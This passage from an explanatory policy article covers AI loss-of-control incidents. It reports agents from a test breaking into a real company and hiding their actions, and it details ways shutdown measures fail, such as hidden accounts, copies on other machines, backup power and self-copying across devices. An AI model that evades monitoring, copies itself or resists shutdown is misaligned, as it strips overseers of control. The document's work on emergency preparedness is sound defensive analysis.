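Researchers have already seen all seven signs, so one sign alone can't justify declaring an emergency. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues therefore add a scale from 0 to 5. Level 1 means the signs appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 3 means there have been several incidents with a consistent pattern in AI systems that people are using. Level 5 means the controls have failed, corrections no longer work and the harm is widespread.

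The attack on Hugging Face is hard to place on this scale. The agents came from a test, which suggests level 1. But they broke into a real company, showed at least three of the signs and hid some of their actions, all of which suggest level 4. A government that tied its emergency powers to such a scale would have to decide in advance how to classify cases like this.

Governments have no agreed threshold for responding to a loss of control over AI. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found no consensus on the best warning signs and no clear point at which an incident should trigger an emergency response.

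A company can also miss the signs while it is looking for them. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's automated monitoring had ten chances to catch each of 40 simulated attacks. It missed half of them all ten times and caught only eight every time. Anthropic reported these results with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, so its monitoring may have improved since.

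### From one data centre to many

Once people recognise a rogue AI, the obvious response is to switch it off. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University paper, ranks the possible steps by severity.

| Step | Who would take it | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and monitor the AI | The developer or the company using it | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
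| Disconnect it and cancel its passwords and accounts | The developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on other people's computers |
| Shut down the data centre | The data centre's operator | The operator refuses or can't be reached, and a court order takes time |
| Force network companies to disconnect the site | Many private companies | They miss one connection, or the government's legal powers prove unsuitable |
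| Cut the site's electricity | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI moves abroad |

The early steps cause little disruption and are precisely targeted, while the last ones also affect people who have nothing to do with the AI. Companies are also building more precise controls. According to Axios, a product from the software company Salesforce lets an operator stop a single request, session or agent, or a whole company's account.

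Cutting off an AI's power could be difficult. Colgan and colleagues conclude that if an AI escaped tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut its power quickly. In two recent events, backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Finding where the AI is running might also be hard, because many more sites can run a model than can train one.

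Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous AI running on known hardware. They expect it to fail if the AI can copy itself elsewhere before officials find it and order a shutdown. Vox notes that commercial models already run across several data centres, so shutting one centre down wouldn't stop them even if they weren't trying to escape.

Against an AI that keeps copying itself, the speed of the response matters as much as its reach. Suppose the number of copies doubles every d days, and people need t days to find and remove each batch. To stop the total from growing, they must remove this share of the copies each time:

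1 − 2^(−t/d)

Zhou and Freeman's work on small models suggested that copies on household devices might take days to double. If they doubled every three days and each round of removal took six, the copies would quadruple between rounds, so people would have to remove three-quarters of them each round to keep the number from growing. The share would fall to about a fifth with daily rounds and rise to 99.9% with monthly ones. The copies would eventually run out of devices to infect, but even then a few remaining copies could start the process again.

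Shutting down the main data centres might leave the AI unable to improve itself, run a factory or outthink its opponents, although it would still exist on household devices.

### Last resorts

Michael Vermeer, the RAND researcher who studied whether AI could cause human extinction, complained to Vox that people suggest "wild options" for stopping a rogue AI as if they were viable. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) assesses three that the United States might be able to use alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. He assumes that the AI has spread around the world, or is about to, and poses an imminent and catastrophic threat.

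People could use another AI against the rogue one. Vermeer describes two versions of this. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needed. A "hunter/killer" would find and delete the rogue AI's copies.

A program built to hunt down a rogue AI would have to be good at breaking into computers and adapting to an opponent. People would want to limit the program to keep it from becoming a second rogue AI, but the limits might also make it lose. Even a built-in off switch could be a weakness, because the rogue AI might find and use it. The hunter could have more computing power, since people could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have only the computers it had stolen.

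Vermeer considers this option more promising than the other two, though highly speculative. It would do the least damage to infrastructure, but digital vermin would also slow down or block computers that people were using. The advantage in computing power would disappear if the rogue AI already controlled the best data centres. People would also need a capable AI they could trust. If the rogue AI was the leading company's newest model, the most obvious candidates would be closely related models.

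Governments could try to shut down the internet to stop the AI from copying itself further and to keep its copies from coordinating. They could interrupt the systems that direct traffic, or physically disconnect important cables and exchanges. But engineers designed the internet to keep working when parts of it fail, and many organisations in many countries run it. Vermeer thinks it would be impossible to physically disconnect all of it in time. Disrupting the systems that direct traffic might be feasible, but a capable AI could find other routes.

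A partial shutdown of the internet could still slow the AI. At best it would contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it without the internet to coordinate. Meanwhile, the shutdown would disrupt payments, emergency services, traffic control, armed forces and the control systems of power and water companies. Some of this disruption might help an AI that was trying to cause a global breakdown.

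The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground. Each explosion would send out an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can damage electronics and power lines over a wide area. The aim would be to destroy the AI's computers or cut off their electricity.

Vermeer doubts that a nuclear electromagnetic pulse would reliably damage the right machines. A windowless building clad in metal can reduce the pulse to a tenth of its strength, and large data centres may have similar protection. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and fire back.

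The pulses could also leave people without electricity and communications while the AI survived in protected machines or restored itself from backups. Vermeer argues that such an attack would make sense only if it damaged the AI more than it damaged people's ability to keep fighting. That condition applies to all three options, but this one is the most likely not to meet it. Where people know which data centres to target, Vermeer would cut the power to those centres instead.

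Vermeer's review shows that nobody should count on a single global measure to regain control. But it is exploratory and leaves out local measures, so it doesn't show that recovery would be impossible. He concludes that governments should plan together in advance so that many countries could act locally at the same time, and that preventing such a crisis matters most.

People might also regain control of important systems without destroying every copy of the AI. The AI would remain a threat but would lose much of its power over people. Ukrainian crews restored power by hand in 2015 while their control systems were still down, and a bank with reliable offline records could rebuild its accounts on clean computers. Smith and colleagues report that participants in all four exercises wanted backup systems for infrastructure such as finance, food and health care.

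### What governments have prepared

Somani and colleagues recommended in July 2025 that governments and AI companies agree on what counts as loss of control and how to detect it. They wanted companies to set out who must be told about a problem and when, and to hold regular drills. They also suggested that governments consider mandatory incident reports, protect whistleblowers and keep track of computing resources. They warned that containment has to be quick because it may not work once an AI controls significant resources.

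Some governments now include AI in their emergency planning. China revised its national emergency plan in February 2025 to cover AI security. The minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament in a written answer that the British government's AI risk register includes loss-of-control scenarios (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). However, a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, found that Britain lacked the emergency powers to respond to a disaster involving AI, TIME reported. The study proposed letting officials compel technology companies to share information and restrict public access to their models.

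UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, proposed by MPs, would let the government give a minister "last-resort powers" over AI in data centres if the AI threatened large-scale harm. Data centres would have to install equipment for shutting down dangerous systems and hold regular emergency exercises, according to Computer Weekly. As of June 2026, the government had not endorsed the amendment. A-Team Insight pointed out that an application spread over several sites might keep running after one of them closed. Lord Clement-Jones later proposed similar powers in the House of Lords and called them a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*.

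In the United States, Representative Ted Lieu and others introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. DW explains that a company whose AI had gone rogue would disable or slow down the processes that kept the AI running, rather than use a physical switch. That could work while the AI depended on the company's computers, but not against copies elsewhere.

An article from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu also describes a proposed seven-day deadline for reporting incidents to a government department, which would have 48 hours to tell Congress about the most serious ones. These deadlines would help officials learn from past incidents, but they are too slow for a takeover that might last only a few weeks.

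The European Union can restrict a model's sale, but that wouldn't stop an AI that had already escaped, because it could keep running without being sold.

There have been few public rehearsals. The Institute for Security and Technology held two exercises on loss of control and found a large gap between AI researchers' and policymakers' understanding of it. Participants in RAND's exercise only played the president's advisers. None of these exercises tested whether real officials could find and shut down a real data centre.

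### Acting early on weak evidence

Officials may act too late if they wait for proof of a takeover, but they will often be wrong if they act on every suspicion. How much evidence they need depends on the losses a shutdown would cause and how likely it is to work. A shutdown is worth ordering when the probability of a real takeover attempt is above C / (s × L), where C is the loss from the shutdown, L is the loss from a takeover and s is the chance that the shutdown would prevent L. The figures below are illustrative and assume that L is 10,000.

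| Action | Cost | Chance of success | Worth doing if the probability of a real attempt is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause one test | 1 | 90% | 0.01% |
| Close a large data centre | 100 | 50% | 2% |
| Shut down much of the internet | 5,000 | 20% | Never |

In the last row, a shutdown does more harm than it prevents, even if the attempt is certainly real. If a takeover were ten times as bad, a shutdown would be worthwhile when the probability of a real attempt was above 25%. People who expect a takeover to kill everyone will therefore accept far more drastic measures than people who expect something like a long blackout, even if they agree on the evidence.

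The early steps need very little evidence, but at the threshold in the first row, a company would pause about 9,000 harmless tests for every dangerous one. Staff who had seen that many false alarms would be tempted to ignore the next. OpenAI has dealt with part of this problem by requiring staff to pause suspicious activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, according to Axios. OpenAI wants shutdowns for severe problems to eventually be fully automatic.

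Such a rule suits an experiment that can resume the next day, but it would be dangerous to apply it to an AI that a hospital or power company couldn't work without. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that American infrastructure is adopting AI faster than it can guard against the risks. As infrastructure comes to depend on AI, shutting it down over a false alarm will do more harm, and officials will want stronger evidence before they order a shutdown. Backup systems that work without AI would let them act sooner.

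The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that mandatory kill switches for AI would be dangerous. One danger is that a hostile government or the rogue AI might gain control of a switch and use it to disable the systems defending against the attack. Requiring two separate organisations to approve the most disruptive orders would reduce this risk but slow the response.

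The law has to strike a similar balance between stopping an AI quickly and preventing wrongful shutdowns. A developer can stop its own model at once, but if a private company refuses, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic way to force it is through the courts, which takes time. Under the proposed British powers, data centre operators would be told about a shutdown as early as possible so that they could challenge it in the High Court. That would protect companies from mistaken or politically motivated orders, but it could give a rogue AI time to move. Allowing a short emergency shutdown first, with a court hearing soon afterwards, would reduce the delay and still limit the harm from a false alarm.

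Colgan and colleagues expect officials to set legal obstacles aside if civilisation is obviously under threat. Legal delays would therefore matter most before that point, when the evidence was still disputed and a shutdown was most likely to work. They also criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop an AI and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision. An official with clear authority would still need to know which building to close, whom to call there and how long its backup generators could run.
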